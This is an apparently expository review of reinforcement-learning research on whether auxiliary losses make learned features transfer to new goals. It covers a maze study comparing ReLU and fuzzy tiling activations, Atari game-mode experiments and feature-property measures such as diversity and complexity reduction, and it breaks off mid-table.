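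To measure what an auxiliary loss contributed, one has to compare the agent with another that had the same network and pre-training but no auxiliary loss. Comparing it with an agent trained from scratch doesn't isolate the loss, because the loss could improve the pre-trained features and still leave them worse than learning from scratch.

### 25,950 results from 150 trunks

The study combines nine training conditions (eight auxiliary losses and none) with three kinds of final trunk layer, which makes 27 agent types. One kind of layer has an adjustable width setting, and the researchers tried four values of it for the agent without an auxiliary loss, which adds three types. They trained each of the 30 types five times, giving 150 trunks. Testing each trunk on 173 goals gives 25,950 agent-task pairs. Miahi's version had one more loss, and so 33 types, 165 trunks and 28,545 pairs.

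The comparison between losses is less precise than these large numbers make it look. Each agent type has 173 × 5 = 865 scores, and Wang and colleagues say the standard errors are therefore quite small. But those scores come from only five trunks, and a trunk that happened to train badly would lower all 173 of its scores.

Suppose that scores vary between trunks with a standard deviation of 1, and between goals by the same amount. Treating all 865 scores as independent gives a standard error of √(2/865), or about 0.05. But the set of goals is fixed, so the relevant standard error comes from the five trunks and is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The first figure is about nine times too small. The actual error factor depends on how much the trunks differ, but testing more goals can't replace training more trunks. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*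 that common practice in the field leads to weak statistical evidence.

### ReLU, FTA and parameter counts

The last layer of the trunk computes 32 numbers, and an activation function transforms each one. The usual choice is ReLU, max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Fuzzy Tiling Activations* (Pan, Banman and White, 2019) proposed an alternative, the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which turns each number into a vector.

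FTA divides a range of values into k bins of width δ, with lower edges c₁ to cₖ. The distance from the input z to bin i is

xᵢ = max(cᵢ − z, 0) + max(z − δ − cᵢ, 0)

The output for bin i is 1 − xᵢ if xᵢ, the distance from the input z to the bin, is less than a threshold η, and zero otherwise. Take four bins of width δ = 0.25 between 0 and 1, with η = 0.25 and z = 0.3. The distances are (0.05, 0, 0.2, 0.45), so the output is (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0). Plain binning would give (0, 1, 0, 0), and a small change in z would not change that output, so the trunk would receive no gradient. Here the trunk does receive a gradient, because the outputs of the partly active neighbouring bins change with z.

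Most FTA outputs are zero. Wang and colleagues used 20 bins between −2 and 2, which turned 32 numbers into 640 features. For an input inside that range, normally only three of its 20 features are active. An update for one state then changes only the weights attached to that state's active features, so it changes the values of other states less.

Switching from ReLU to FTA changes the number of features as well as the activation function, so the researchers added ReLU(L), a ReLU trunk with 640 features. The table shows the number of parameters in each network, calculated from the published layer sizes by counting the weights and one bias per output unit or channel. For example, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 × 32 + 32 = 32,800 parameters.

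| Part of the network | ReLU | FTA | ReLU(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 9,776 | 9,776 | 9,776 |
| Last trunk layer | 32,800 | 32,800 | 656,000 |
| Value head, first layer | 2,112 | 41,024 | 41,024 |
| Value head, other layers | 4,420 | 4,420 | 4,420 |
| Total | 49,108 | 88,020 | 711,220 |
| Features passed to the value head | 32 | 640 | 640 |

Two agents in the same column match in every row whatever their auxiliary loss, so comparing them isolates the loss. Agents in different columns are less closely matched. FTA has as many trunk parameters as ReLU, but its value head has seven times as many as ReLU's. Its value head is the same size as ReLU(L)'s, but ReLU(L)'s trunk has 16 times as many parameters as FTA's. No ReLU network can match FTA in both trunk and value head, because ReLU needs extra weights to produce 640 features and FTA doesn't.

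Comparing FTA with both ReLU networks still narrows down the explanations. If FTA beats only the small ReLU network, the larger value head might be the reason. If it beats both, neither the size of the trunk nor the number of features is enough to explain the gain. Pan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on small control tasks. A ReLU network as wide as the FTA layer didn't reproduce FTA's gains, and in some cases did much worse than a narrow one. When they varied the width from 128 to 1,024 features on a lunar landing task, more bins helped FTA, but more ReLU units brought no clear benefit.

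The activation function affects scores even without transfer. In Miahi's runs, agents that learned each goal from scratch averaged 7.63 with ReLU and 8.49 with FTA. Someone who added a new loss and FTA together, then compared that agent with an ordinary ReLU agent, could easily credit the loss with this difference.

The table also shows that the frozen and scratch agents have very different learning problems. With ReLU, a frozen agent adjusts only the 6,532 parameters of its value head, while the scratch agent adjusts all 49,108. The frozen agent has less to learn but can't repair poor features. The input agent's value head takes 675 numbers as input, so it has 47,684 parameters, nearly as many as the whole ReLU network.

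### What still differs between the losses

Matching the trunk and value head doesn't match everything else. The eight losses came with different weights, and some brought more than a new target:

| Auxiliary loss | What the head predicts | Weight λ | What else it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input reconstruction | The image | 0.0001 | A larger auxiliary head |
| Next-state prediction | The change in the features | 0.001 | A contrastive term |
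| Successor features | The discounted sum of future features | 1 | A second head that predicts reward |
| Reward prediction | The next reward | 1 | Nothing |
| Position | The agent's coordinates | 0.0001 | Coordinates from the simulator |
| One imagined goal | Action values for a goal in the centre | 1 | Rewards for another goal |
| Five imagined goals | Action values for the centre and the four corners | 1 | Rewards for five other goals |
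| Augmented temporal contrast (ATC) | Which image came three steps later | 1 | Shifted images and extra networks |

According to Miahi, the researchers started each loss with a weight of 1, and if the agent failed to learn the training task in any of five runs, they divided the weight by ten and tried again. This rule finds a weight that doesn't interfere with the training task, but that may not be the best weight for transfer. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal's VizDoom experiments suggest that the choice of weight can matter a lot.

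The weights aren't directly comparable, because the losses have different scales. Reconstruction error is a sum over 675 numbers, so even a weight of 0.0001 leaves a noticeable loss at the start of training. But once the decoder has learned to draw the empty maze, the part of the loss that could teach the trunk where the agent is becomes very small. The study scales the image to lie between −1 and 1, so the decoder's error in the agent's cell is at most 3 × 2² = 12. After weighting, this is 0.0012, the same as the squared error of a value estimate that is off by 0.035. If reconstruction does poorly in this study, the reason may be the weight as much as the target.

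Each of the eight losses in the table had a single weight for all three kinds of trunk, and that weight may also suit one activation function better than another. Miahi tested an additional loss that pulls together the features of states close in time, and settled on a weight of 0.1 for ReLU but 0.00001 for FTA.

The auxiliary heads differ in size too. Wang and colleagues kept most of them smaller than the value head so that the trunk would have to do more of the computation. But the reconstruction head begins with a layer of 1,024 units, compared with 64 for most of the others. On a 32-feature trunk, this layer has 33,792 parameters, 16 times as many as a 64-unit layer. Some of the extra size may be unavoidable, since the head has to produce a whole image, but a larger head can also fit its target while relying less on the trunk's features.

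The position loss and the imagined goals give the agent information that it wouldn't normally have. The five imagined goals are also among the 173 transfer tasks, so the imagined-goal loss trains the trunk on part of the test. Five goals are too few to change the average much directly, but they are spread across the maze, and most other goals are on the way to one of them. If this loss transfers well, it may be because someone who knew the test tasks chose the targets. The result would then be weak evidence about losses that an agent could use without that knowledge.

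ATC differs most from the others because it also trains on randomly shifted copies of the images. The researchers tested the effect of the shifts by giving a ReLU agent the shifted images without the contrastive loss, and it transferred about as well as the agent with ATC. When Miahi removed the shifts from ATC, the ReLU version did much worse, while the two 640-feature versions barely changed. Most of ATC's benefit to the small network therefore seems to come from the augmentation. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that augmentation alone often does as well as augmentation with a self-supervised loss.

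### Tuning and training time

The only setting the researchers tuned for every agent was the step size, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. They tried five values in each phase and kept the one with the best average score over five runs. In the transfer phase, they did this separately for each goal. Tuning was necessary because their early results were not very consistent until they trained the agents properly.

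But the runs used to choose the step size also produced the reported scores. The best of five noisy averages tends to be too high, and this bias is larger for noisier agents. The scratch agent's step size was also chosen from five values, so much of the bias probably cancels out. ATC had an extra advantage because its loss had its own learning rate, chosen from six values. Miahi also tried several values for ATC's other settings, though the original ones turned out best.

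Because each trunk was saved when its agent first succeeded, the agents trained for different numbers of steps. A fixed number of steps would have given them equal training but left some much better at the task than others. Saving at first success is closer to the test proposed for the sceptical view, which compares agents once they have reached the same score. When the researchers let the agents continue training, several properties they measured in the features stayed roughly constant. They took this as evidence that longer training wouldn't have mattered, although it isn't a direct test of transfer.

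Finally, each agent collected its own experience. A loss that changes the features early in training also changes the agent's choices, and therefore which images the trunk trains on. Random starting cells reduce this effect in the maze, but in a game where progress reveals new screens, two agents with identical networks could learn from very different data. The comparison would then measure the total effect of adding the loss, including its effect on exploration.

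### Controls that capacity matching doesn't provide

Even a comparison between perfectly matched networks can leave open whether the auxiliary loss or the value loss produced the features. Blocking the value gradient from the trunk partly answers this question. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on Atari with their random predictions and three established auxiliary losses: pixel control, a contrastive loss, and value predictions at several discount factors. With the value gradient blocked, only the agent with random predictions beat the ordinary actor-critic agent.

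Their experiment in an empty room of 7 by 7 cells illustrates the control. The agent moved at random and had to estimate each cell's value, with a reward at one cell in the top row. Because the policy was fixed, the researchers could calculate the true values and measure the error exactly. They trained the trunk only to predict a signal that was 1 whenever a wall blocked the agent's move.

Predicting the discounted sum of this signal was no better than leaving the trunk untrained. The room is symmetric, so the sum is the same in all four corners, and features that only predict the sum need not differ between corners. But the corners have different values, because the reward is in only one place. Predicting what would happen after particular sequences of three moves distinguished the cells well enough to match a network trained on the values themselves. If the value gradient had also reached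 the trunk, it could have taught the trunk to distinguish the corners and hidden the weakness of the sum as a target.

Zheng and colleagues also matched the number of predictions, so that a gain could not come just from having more of them. On six Atari games, they compared long sequences of action-conditional predictions with simple discounted sums, and gave the discounted-sum agent extra random features until both agents made the same number. For a game with 18 actions, each agent made 16 + 8 × 16 × 18 = 2,320 predictions. The action-conditional agent did better in three games, about as well in two and worse in one.

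Blocking the value gradient doesn't show how much an auxiliary loss adds to ordinary training, where both gradients reach the trunk. In Voelcker and colleagues' results on small games, next-observation prediction did better than latent self-prediction when each trained the trunk alone, but worse when each was trained alongside the value loss. A study of transfer would ideally include both conditions. The maze study includes only joint training, so its results are about combinations of the value loss and an auxiliary loss.

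Researchers also control for confounds other than capacity. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin separated the effect of the loss from that of the extra input by comparing agents with the same training budget and the same five seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). The loss made results more consistent between seeds. Li and colleagues controlled for augmentation on their simulated control tasks by feeding shifted images to both the reinforcement-learning loss and the self-supervised loss, which made an agent with augmentation and no extra loss a fair baseline.

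Matching seeds can also make a comparison more precise. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested an agent with and without its auxiliary loss on Catch, a simple grid game whose actions or rewards sometimes changed partway through. It used 18 seeds, subtracted one agent's score from the other's within each seed, and included all 18 differences, whether or not the agents had recovered after the change. Suppose each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 10 across seeds. If the two agents' scores are uncorrelated, the average difference over 18 seeds has a standard error of 3.3. If the correlation is 0.5, because both agents tend to score poorly on the same seeds, the standard error falls to 2.4. Matching helps less when the agents soon start to behave differently, because they then face different situations even with the same seed.

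### A checklist for comparing auxiliary losses

Patterson and colleagues point out that popular algorithms are sensitive to their settings and to details of implementation. Several questions help to judge whether a reported gain comes from the auxiliary loss:

- Did the trunk, the value head or the activation function change along with the loss? The parameter counts of the trunk and the value head need separate checks, because a method can match one and not the other.
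- Did the agent without the loss receive the same inputs, the same augmentation and the same number of gradient updates? UNREAL reused stored experience and its baseline didn't.
- How did the researchers choose the weight of the loss, and did the baseline get as much tuning? A loss that fails at one weight may work at another.
- How many trunks did they train independently? Testing the same trunk on more tasks doesn't increase this number.
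- Did the runs that selected the settings also produce the reported scores? Fresh runs with the chosen settings would remove the bias.
- Does the auxiliary target contain information about the test tasks, or information that the agent couldn't get by itself?
- What does the baseline establish? Beating an agent that learns from scratch shows that features transfer. Only a comparison with the same pre-trained network without the loss can show that the loss is the reason.
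- Did the trunk stay frozen on the new task? If it kept learning, a good starting point for training could produce the same gain as reusable features.

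## Which auxiliary losses transferred, and to which tasks

In the maze study, successor-feature prediction was among the best auxiliary losses with one activation function and among the worst with another, so the study doesn't support a general ranking. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, frozen features often beat learning from scratch, but with ReLU many of the auxiliary losses produced features that didn't beat it.

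### The eight losses in the maze

The table gives the main results over all the goals. The scratch agent in each column uses that column's activation function.

| Auxiliary loss | ReLU (32 features) | FTA (640 features) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Worse than scratch | Better than scratch |
| Successor features | Among the worst | Among the best |
| Five imagined goals | Best, and better than scratch | Worse than no auxiliary loss |
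| Augmented temporal contrast (ATC) | Good, but no better than shifted images alone | Good, but not significantly better than the best others |
| Input reconstruction | Generally not useful | Generally not useful |
| Reward prediction | Generally not useful | Generally not useful |

A single imagined goal also worked well with ReLU. Wang and colleagues don't describe next-state prediction or position prediction as especially good or bad.

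The failure of reward prediction is easy to understand in this maze. Only a move into the goal earns a reward, so at most 4 of the 688 combinations of cell and move have a target other than zero. A head that always predicts zero is almost always right. The few exceptions reflect only where the training goal was, which doesn't help once the goal has moved.

Reconstruction may have failed partly because its weight was tiny, and it does transfer in other settings. In *Representation Matters*, Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2020) trained several image encoders on data from a simulated robot arm that had learned to stack blocks. They then held the encoders fixed while new agents learned to lift, stack and push blocks. Agents using the three encoders trained to reconstruct images often did nearly as well as agents given the simulator's state, while agents that learned from raw pixels failed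 in the time allowed. These encoders were trained offline, with no value loss also shaping the features, and the blocks were the same in all three tasks.

The order within each column is uncertain because each entry is based on five trunks. Wang and colleagues also picked the best loss for each activation function after seeing the transfer scores, which somewhat inflates the winners' results. The reversal for successor features is more informative than small differences in rank, because a researcher who tested only ReLU would have dropped successor features and recommended imagined goals, while testing only FTA would have led to the opposite choice.

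### Why the activation function mattered more than any loss

Switching from ReLU to FTA changed transfer more than adding any auxiliary loss did. Almost all the FTA trunks beat an FTA agent that learned from scratch. This baseline was harder to beat than the ReLU one, because FTA agents also learned faster from scratch. The FTA trunks varied less between runs, and the worst trunk for each loss was a ReLU one.

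Wang and colleagues suggest that FTA networks may already extract general features, leaving little for an auxiliary loss to add. That would explain why imagined goals stopped helping, but not why they did harm or why successor features did so well.

The successor-feature result may arise because the loss computes its targets from the features themselves, so poor features give poor targets. An FTA feature is active only when one of the trunk's 32 outputs falls in a narrow range. If it marks part of the maze, its successor feature is roughly the expected number of visits to that part, which is useful for many goals. A ReLU feature that the value loss has shaped around one goal has a successor feature that mostly concerns that goal. The study didn't test this explanation.

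Later work on successor features partly avoids this dependence. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trained one encoder to describe states and another to define the rewards the agent might face, using data without rewards to predict the successor features of many policies. The maze agent used one set of features for both purposes and predicted only what its current policy would encounter. On 65 movement, navigation and manipulation tasks, TD-JEPA matched or beat the best earlier methods for acting on a new reward function without further training. Separate encoders worked better than a shared one, and reusing the learned features for ordinary reinforcement learning beat learning from scratch. But successor-feature prediction is TD-JEPA's main objective, so these results don't show that it works as an auxiliary loss beside a value loss.

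### Nearby goals and distant goals

The average over 173 goals hides how much the ReLU trunks' transfer depended on similarity to the training goal. On the most similar goals, many ReLU trunks transferred very well, better than the FTA trunks. On less similar goals, they scored significantly below the scratch agent and nearly as low as the agent with no trunk. Some auxiliary losses raised the ReLU average, but none produced successful transfer to the less similar goals. The FTA scores barely changed with goal similarity.

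Suppose an open room has the training goal in its top right corner. Cell A is two rows below the goal and eight columns to its left, and cell B is eight rows below and two columns to the left. Both are ten moves from the goal, and from either cell, moving up or right brings the agent one move closer, while moving down or left takes it one move farther away. Each action therefore has the same value in A as in B, so the value loss doesn't train the trunk to distinguish the two cells.

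If the goal moves one column to the left, both cells are nine steps away, and the same features still work. If it moves to the middle of the diagonal between the cells, the agent must go right or down from A and left or up from B. A head that receives identical features for both cells has to rank the actions the same way in both, so it will be wrong in at least one. An agent with a frozen trunk can't correct this, but the agent trained from scratch can learn to tell the cells apart.

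A wider layer doesn't remove the problem. The ReLU trunk with 640 features has room to represent A and B differently, but the value loss still doesn't require it to. Wang and colleagues found the same drop on distant goals with this trunk, although its average was better than the small ReLU trunk's and worse than FTA's. With the extra width, reconstruction improved and ATC got worse, but neither change was significant.

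Auxiliary losses that train the network to predict values for more than one goal should separate A from B, and imagined goals do this directly. Wang and colleagues liken imagined goals to waypoints that teach the network how to reach different parts of the maze. Yet even with five of them, ReLU features didn't transfer to the less similar goals. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues set the discount factor for these predictions to 0.9 so that the agent could focus on the main task. At that setting, a goal twenty moves away has a value of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, compared with 0.83 at the main task's 0.99. Distant cells therefore add little to the loss, so it does less to make the trunk's features accurate for them.

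### The failure of linear value heads

All the results so far depend on a value head with two hidden layers. When Wang and colleagues made the values a linear function of the features, no frozen trunk beat learning from scratch, whichever auxiliary loss or activation function they used. They had tried hard to make the linear version work, even changing the exploration schedule because the linear agents had trouble learning the first task.

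This is awkward for the theory of auxiliary predictions, most of which assumes a linear head. Part of the difficulty with ReLU is that the maze has 173 cells, while 32 features plus a constant can span at most 33 dimensions, so a linear head can't fit most value functions exactly. But FTA's 640 features could in principle span all 173 dimensions, and they failed too.

Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that reusable features may emerge in earlier layers. In the non-linear design, the new head relearns the last three layers, and only the layers below them are frozen. In the linear design, every layer before the output is frozen, including the last one, which was trained to make one goal's values easy to compute. On this interpretation, the representation ends and the value function begins some way before the output, so freezing too many layers keeps the part specialised to that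 goal.

The linear head may also fail because it is hard to train, even on good features. Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, trained Rainbow, an agent that adds six improvements to DQN, on three Atari games. They then froze four of its five layers and relearned only the last one. When they did this on the same game, the frozen features were known to support a good last layer, because the original one gave good values. The agent learned faster and scored higher than from scratch in *Krull*, but it gained nothing in *Berzerk* and never learned a useful policy in *River Raid*. With only three runs per condition, these results are imprecise, but they mean that a failed linear transfer doesn't prove that the features lack the information.

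Wulfmeier and colleagues found a related problem. One of their encoders compressed the whole scene into two numbers. A decoder could still reconstruct the image from them, but the information was in a form that agents couldn't easily use. Agents given these numbers failed to solve the tasks, even with non-linear networks.

Linear heads can succeed with features trained on many more predictions. *Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) increased the number of auxiliary tasks and the size of the network together, with targets based on the successor measure, which generalises expected visits to states. On Atari games, a linear value function on these features performed comparably to established algorithms after only about 4 million interactions with the game's reward. We would expect this from the span argument when there are many predictions. Because the network grew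 along with the number of tasks, it is unclear how much of the performance came from the auxiliary tasks. The features were also used for the original games, not altered versions of them.

### Frozen features across Atari game modes

Wang and colleagues also tested frozen features on Atari 2600 game modes, the variations players could select on the original cartridges. They trained Rainbow for 200 million frames on the default mode of *Freeway*, *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. Then they froze its convolutional layers and trained new value layers for 10 million frames on each of the other modes.

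Learning with the frozen features generally beat learning from scratch. Agents with a frozen trunk of random weights generally couldn't learn the new mode at all, so training the trunk had mattered. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, features learned in the default mode, which has thin, slow traffic, helped even in modes with trucks, heavier traffic and varying speeds. Unlike a new goal in the maze, these modes change the images and the dynamics.

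The experiment doesn't isolate an auxiliary loss, because every pre-trained agent used the same Rainbow algorithm. Wang and colleagues describe Rainbow as a kind of auxiliary-task agent, since it has separate heads for a state's value and each action's advantage, and it predicts the whole distribution of returns. But the agent computes its action values from those outputs, so it can't discard them after training. Testing an auxiliary loss would require pre-training Rainbow with and without one, then freezing and retraining both versions in the same way.

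In Atari, only the convolutional layers are frozen. They pass 3,136 features to two new heads with 512 hidden units each, so the first layers of these heads alone have more than three million weights, whereas the new head in the maze had 6,532 parameters with ReLU. Transfer in Atari therefore shows that the early visual layers are reusable, but the new layers still have a lot to learn.

### When the trunk keeps learning

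Most earlier work on game modes fine-tuned the network instead of freezing it. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) trained DQN for 50 million frames on a default mode, then 50 million on a new one. For some agents, the first stage also used dropout, which randomly switches off units, and a penalty on large weights. The table shows average scores over five runs.

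| Game and change from the default mode | From scratch | Whole network fine-tuned | Whole network, regularised first | Regularised convolutional layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, more and faster traffic | 4.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 0.7 |
| *Hero*, start at level 5 | 1,425 | 497 | 4,105 | 1,949 |
| *Hero*, start at a later level | 326 | 93 | 211 | 455 |
| *Breakout*, hidden bricks | 67.6 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 63.7 |
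| *Space Invaders*, moving shields | 754 | 926 | 1,034 | 998 |

Regularising the first phase of training helped in every row of the table, without any auxiliary prediction. However, the fine-tuned agents had seen twice as many frames in total as the agents trained from scratch. The regularised agents still did better than agents trained on the new mode for 100 million frames in *Freeway*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, but did worse in both versions of *Hero*.

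The last column shows why fine-tuning a whole network is a poor test of its features: the network keeps its old value head, which carries the old behaviour. In *Freeway*, Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the old network biased the agent to go up, where the reward is. When they kept only the convolutional layers, the *Freeway* score fell to almost nothing. In the later version of *Hero*, keeping only these layers worked better than keeping the whole network, where the old behaviour may have interfered.

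On *Freeway*, frozen Rainbow features and fine-tuned DQN features gave opposite results. The agents used different algorithms and trained on the default mode for different lengths of time, and neither study separates the effects of these two differences.

*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) covered all 72 modes of the three games that Wang and colleagues later used. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Rainbow for 10 million steps, a twentieth of its original training. In most cases the fine-tuned agent beat both the unadapted agent and one trained from scratch for 10 million steps. The gains were uneven, and the default mode was often not the best one to start from. The scores may also be somewhat high, because the researchers tuned settings separately for each mode and reported the three best agents. Like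 the DQN experiments, this one transferred the value head as well as the features, so Wang and colleagues considered it an open question whether frozen features alone would work.

Transfer between entirely different Atari games is weaker. Tyo and Lipton found that fine-tuning transplanted layers generally worked better than freezing them. In *River Raid*, all six transplanted agents showed negative transfer when the layers were frozen and two did when they were fine-tuned, but none beat training from scratch. Fine-tuning thus did more to reduce the damage from bad features than to reveal good ones. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports little difference between learning from scratch and fine-tuning an agent trained on ten games, whether or not the later layers were reinitialized.

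*Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares training objectives in a robotics experiment with a cleaner form of fine-tuning. The team pre-trained an image encoder on a small set of successful demonstrations, copied the encoder and the first layer of the value network into a new agent, reset everything else, and let the whole agent learn. TD learning alone gave useful but limited features, because the value network could predict progress in a successful demonstration from the position of the robot's arm, with little use of the camera images.

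A further loss required the network to value good actions above others, which depends on where the objects are. Across 18 simulated tasks, the combined objective made learning 2.08 times as sample-efficient as starting from a random encoder, and raised the average success rate from 81.0% to 91.7%. Encoders trained by imitation, with a time-contrastive loss or on general image data gave little or no improvement. The new agent faced the same task as the demonstrations, so this is evidence about which objectives produce features useful for estimating values, not about transfer to new tasks.

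### Auxiliary losses under changed conditions

Two studies from 2026 tested auxiliary losses on tasks that differ from the training tasks, though in agents that predict actions instead of values. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooking game in which an agent has to cooperate with a partner it has never met. The agent, a transformer trained to predict actions from long records of play, has to adapt from the history of the game without changing its weights. An auxiliary loss for predicting the next observation made scores slightly steadier in familiar kitchens, but the agent still failed in new ones.

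They also tried giving the agent its partner's past actions as an extra input, which isn't an auxiliary loss. This raised the average return from 8.10 to 9.01 in familiar kitchens but lowered it from 2.57 to −0.45 in new ones. An agent that moved at random averaged 8.0 in the new kitchens, so the trained agents had little skill there that an auxiliary loss could have preserved. The result is weak evidence about features, but it is another case where an improvement in familiar settings didn't carry over to new ones.

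*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) studied robot policies that were also trained to predict the future, for example by generating video. The auxiliary objectives lowered performance in familiar settings, apparently by taking capacity away from the policy. Video generation improved performance by 13.32% when the camera's viewpoint changed, but didn't help when the robot or the layout of the scene changed. Predicting video presumably teaches a network how a scene looks from different positions, but much less about what to do when the layout is different.

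Both studies found no benefit from auxiliary objectives under changed layouts. The maze study asked for less, because its walls never moved.

### What each view gains and loses

The results for successor features with FTA and imagined goals with ReLU support the claim that extra predictions make features more general, but the evidence against it is stronger. FTA features transferred without any auxiliary loss, and no auxiliary loss made ReLU features transfer to the less similar goals. The linear-head failure also weakens the theory behind the claim, at least for networks with one auxiliary loss instead of hundreds of predictions.

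Two results fit the view that an auxiliary loss determines which information the features keep. Reward prediction, whose target concerned the goal, transferred poorly when the goal moved, and the robots coped with a new viewpoint but not a new layout. Researchers can't yet use this view to choose a target in advance, because the same successor-feature target gave opposite results on two trunks. The information a loss keeps therefore depends on the network as well as the target.

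The best evidence that auxiliary losses mainly help training is that simpler methods had similar effects. Shifting the input images matched the contrastive loss, and dropout with a weight penalty improved transfer between game modes without any extra prediction task. But successful training did not guarantee reusable features. In the maze study, all the agents had learned the first task before the researchers froze their features, yet reusing those features ranged from better than learning from scratch to much worse.

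The sceptical explanation based on network size fits the maze results poorly. The largest trunk in the study, the 640-feature ReLU one, failed on the same distant goals as the small one, while FTA did better with far fewer trunk parameters.

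## Whether measurable properties of the features explain transfer

Successor-feature prediction produced trunks that transferred well with FTA but poorly with ReLU, so we can't predict transfer from the auxiliary loss alone. Wang and colleagues scored all 150 trunks on six properties that might make features reusable, then compared the scores with how well the trunks transferred to the 173 goals. If a score predicted transfer, researchers could use it to choose between losses without testing each one on new tasks. Some scores did separate the worst ReLU trunks from the better ones, but none predicted transfer reliably across networks.

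### The six measures

Five of the measures use 1,000 transitions that an agent collected by moving at random. Write φᵢ for the features of state i, and V(φᵢ) for the highest action value that the head gives that state on the training task. Two distances appear in several formulas, one between values and one between features:

dᵥ(i, j) = |V(φᵢ) − V(φⱼ)|

dₛ(i, j) = ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖

Complexity reduction is high when values change slowly as the features change:

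complexity reduction = 1 − L / L_max, where L is the average of dᵥ(i, j) / dₛ(i, j) over all pairs of states

L_max is the largest L of any trunk at any point in training. A small L means that the trunk has done most of the difficult computation, so the head only has to learn a simple function, which should be quick.

Dynamics awareness compares each state with the state that follows it and with a random state:

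dynamics awareness = 1 − (average feature distance to the next state) / (average feature distance to a random state)

Features with a high score place two states close together when the agent can move quickly between them. Successor features also reflect this structure, which is useful for many goals.

Diversity is meant to be low when a trunk has specialised in one value function:

diversity = 1 − the average of min( [dᵥ / max dᵥ] / [dₛ / max dₛ + 0.01], 1 ) over all pairs of states

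A specialised trunk gives similar features to states with similar values, so a new head can't separate them, as with cells A and B in the open room.

Orthogonality is high when the feature vectors of different states are close to right angles:

orthogonality = 1 − the average of |φᵢ·φⱼ| / (‖φᵢ‖‖φⱼ‖) over all pairs of states

With a linear head, updating the value of one state then has little effect on the others. Sparsity is the average share of a state's features that equal zero. Sparse features take less computation, and each update changes fewer weights, as with FTA.

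Non-interference is 1 − I / I_max, where I is the average of the largest tenth of the increases in squared TD error, measured on sampled transitions over every 64 updates. A high score means that learning about some states seldom damages what the network has learned about others.

A trunk that gives every state the same features has an orthogonality of 0, and its head can't learn to tell states apart. A one-hot code for the 173 cells has an orthogonality of 1, with only one nonzero feature in each cell. A linear head could fit any value function using this code, but it would have to learn each cell's value separately. Moderate scores may therefore be better than extreme ones.

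### Diversity worked out for four states

Suppose four states have values 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the trunk's only feature is the value itself. There are 16 ordered pairs, counting each state with itself. Eight pairs have values that differ by 0.5, and each contributes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or 0.980. The top and bottom states form two pairs, which each contribute 1/1.01, or 0.990. The other six pairs have equal values and contribute 0. The total is 9.82 and the average is 0.61, so diversity is 1 − 0.61, or 0.39.

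Adding a second feature that is +1 and −1 on the two middle states and 0 on the others puts the middle states 2 apart, which is now the largest distance. Each middle state is √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.118 from the top and bottom states, or 0.559 after dividing by 2, so those eight pairs contribute 0.5/0.569 = 0.879 each. The top and bottom states are 0.5 apart after scaling, and the formula caps their ratio, 1/0.51, at 1. The total falls to 9.03 and diversity rises to 0.44.

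The second feature matters a great deal for transfer, because without it the head has to give the middle states the same value on every task. But adding it raises the score by only 0.05, and none of the rise comes from separating the middle states. Their values are equal on the training task, so that pair contributes 0 with or without the feature. A one-hot code would score 0.63, the highest possible score for these four values. The maximum therefore depends on the training task's value function as well as on the features.

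### What the best trunks had in common

FTA trunks scored high on complexity reduction and diversity, while ReLU trunks scored low to medium, with no overlap between the two groups. FTA trunks were mostly sparse, although the sparsest trunks used ReLU. Non-interference was high for nearly every trunk and didn't help explain transfer. Miahi suspects the maze is too small for interference to matter, because the agent can store experience from every cell.

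ReLU trunks transferred clearly worse when complexity reduction or diversity was low. But trunks with similar scores on a property could transfer very differently, and sparsity had no clear relationship with transfer.

Wang and colleagues also examined the three best trunks for each activation function. Compared with other trunks using the same activation function, these had high complexity reduction, medium-high dynamics awareness, and medium orthogonality and sparsity, and none was extreme on any property. The researchers suggest that FTA transfers well mainly because it naturally produces high complexity reduction and diversity. But the three best FTA trunks were among the lowest in their group on both.

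Miahi plotted the raw slope L, which is lower when complexity reduction is higher. Transfer improved as L fell towards 0.03 and got worse below that. L ranged from 5.06 down to 0.07 for ReLU trunks and was 0.03 or less for all FTA trunks. Miahi's explanation is that a trunk with an extremely low L makes the training task's values too easy to compute and overfits to them. That may be right, but only FTA trunks had an L that low, so the effect of the low slope can't be separated from other effects of FTA.

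For the best trunks, the paper reports medium diversity and medium orthogonality, while the thesis reports high diversity and low orthogonality.

### How imagined goals changed the features

The loss that predicted values for five imagined goals is the clearest example of a loss changing the measured properties. It helped transfer with ReLU and harmed it with FTA, and its effects on dynamics awareness and orthogonality match those results. Dynamics awareness rose in the ReLU trunks and fell in the FTA trunks. Orthogonality rose in both, from very low to moderate with ReLU and to much higher values with FTA, probably into the range where trunks transferred less well.

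This loss very likely caused the changed scores, because the network and training task were the same with and without it. It is less certain that the changed scores caused the change in transfer. The imagined goals are also test goals, so the loss could have improved ReLU's transfer directly. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear why the same loss affected the two kinds of trunk so differently.

### Rainbow's features on Atari

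The researchers also scored the convolutional layers of their Rainbow agents, which had transferred to new modes of three Atari games, and compared them with the same layers before training. Raw complexity, the average slope L, fell sharply:

| Game | L after training | L with random weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 0.029 | 4.178 | 144 times |
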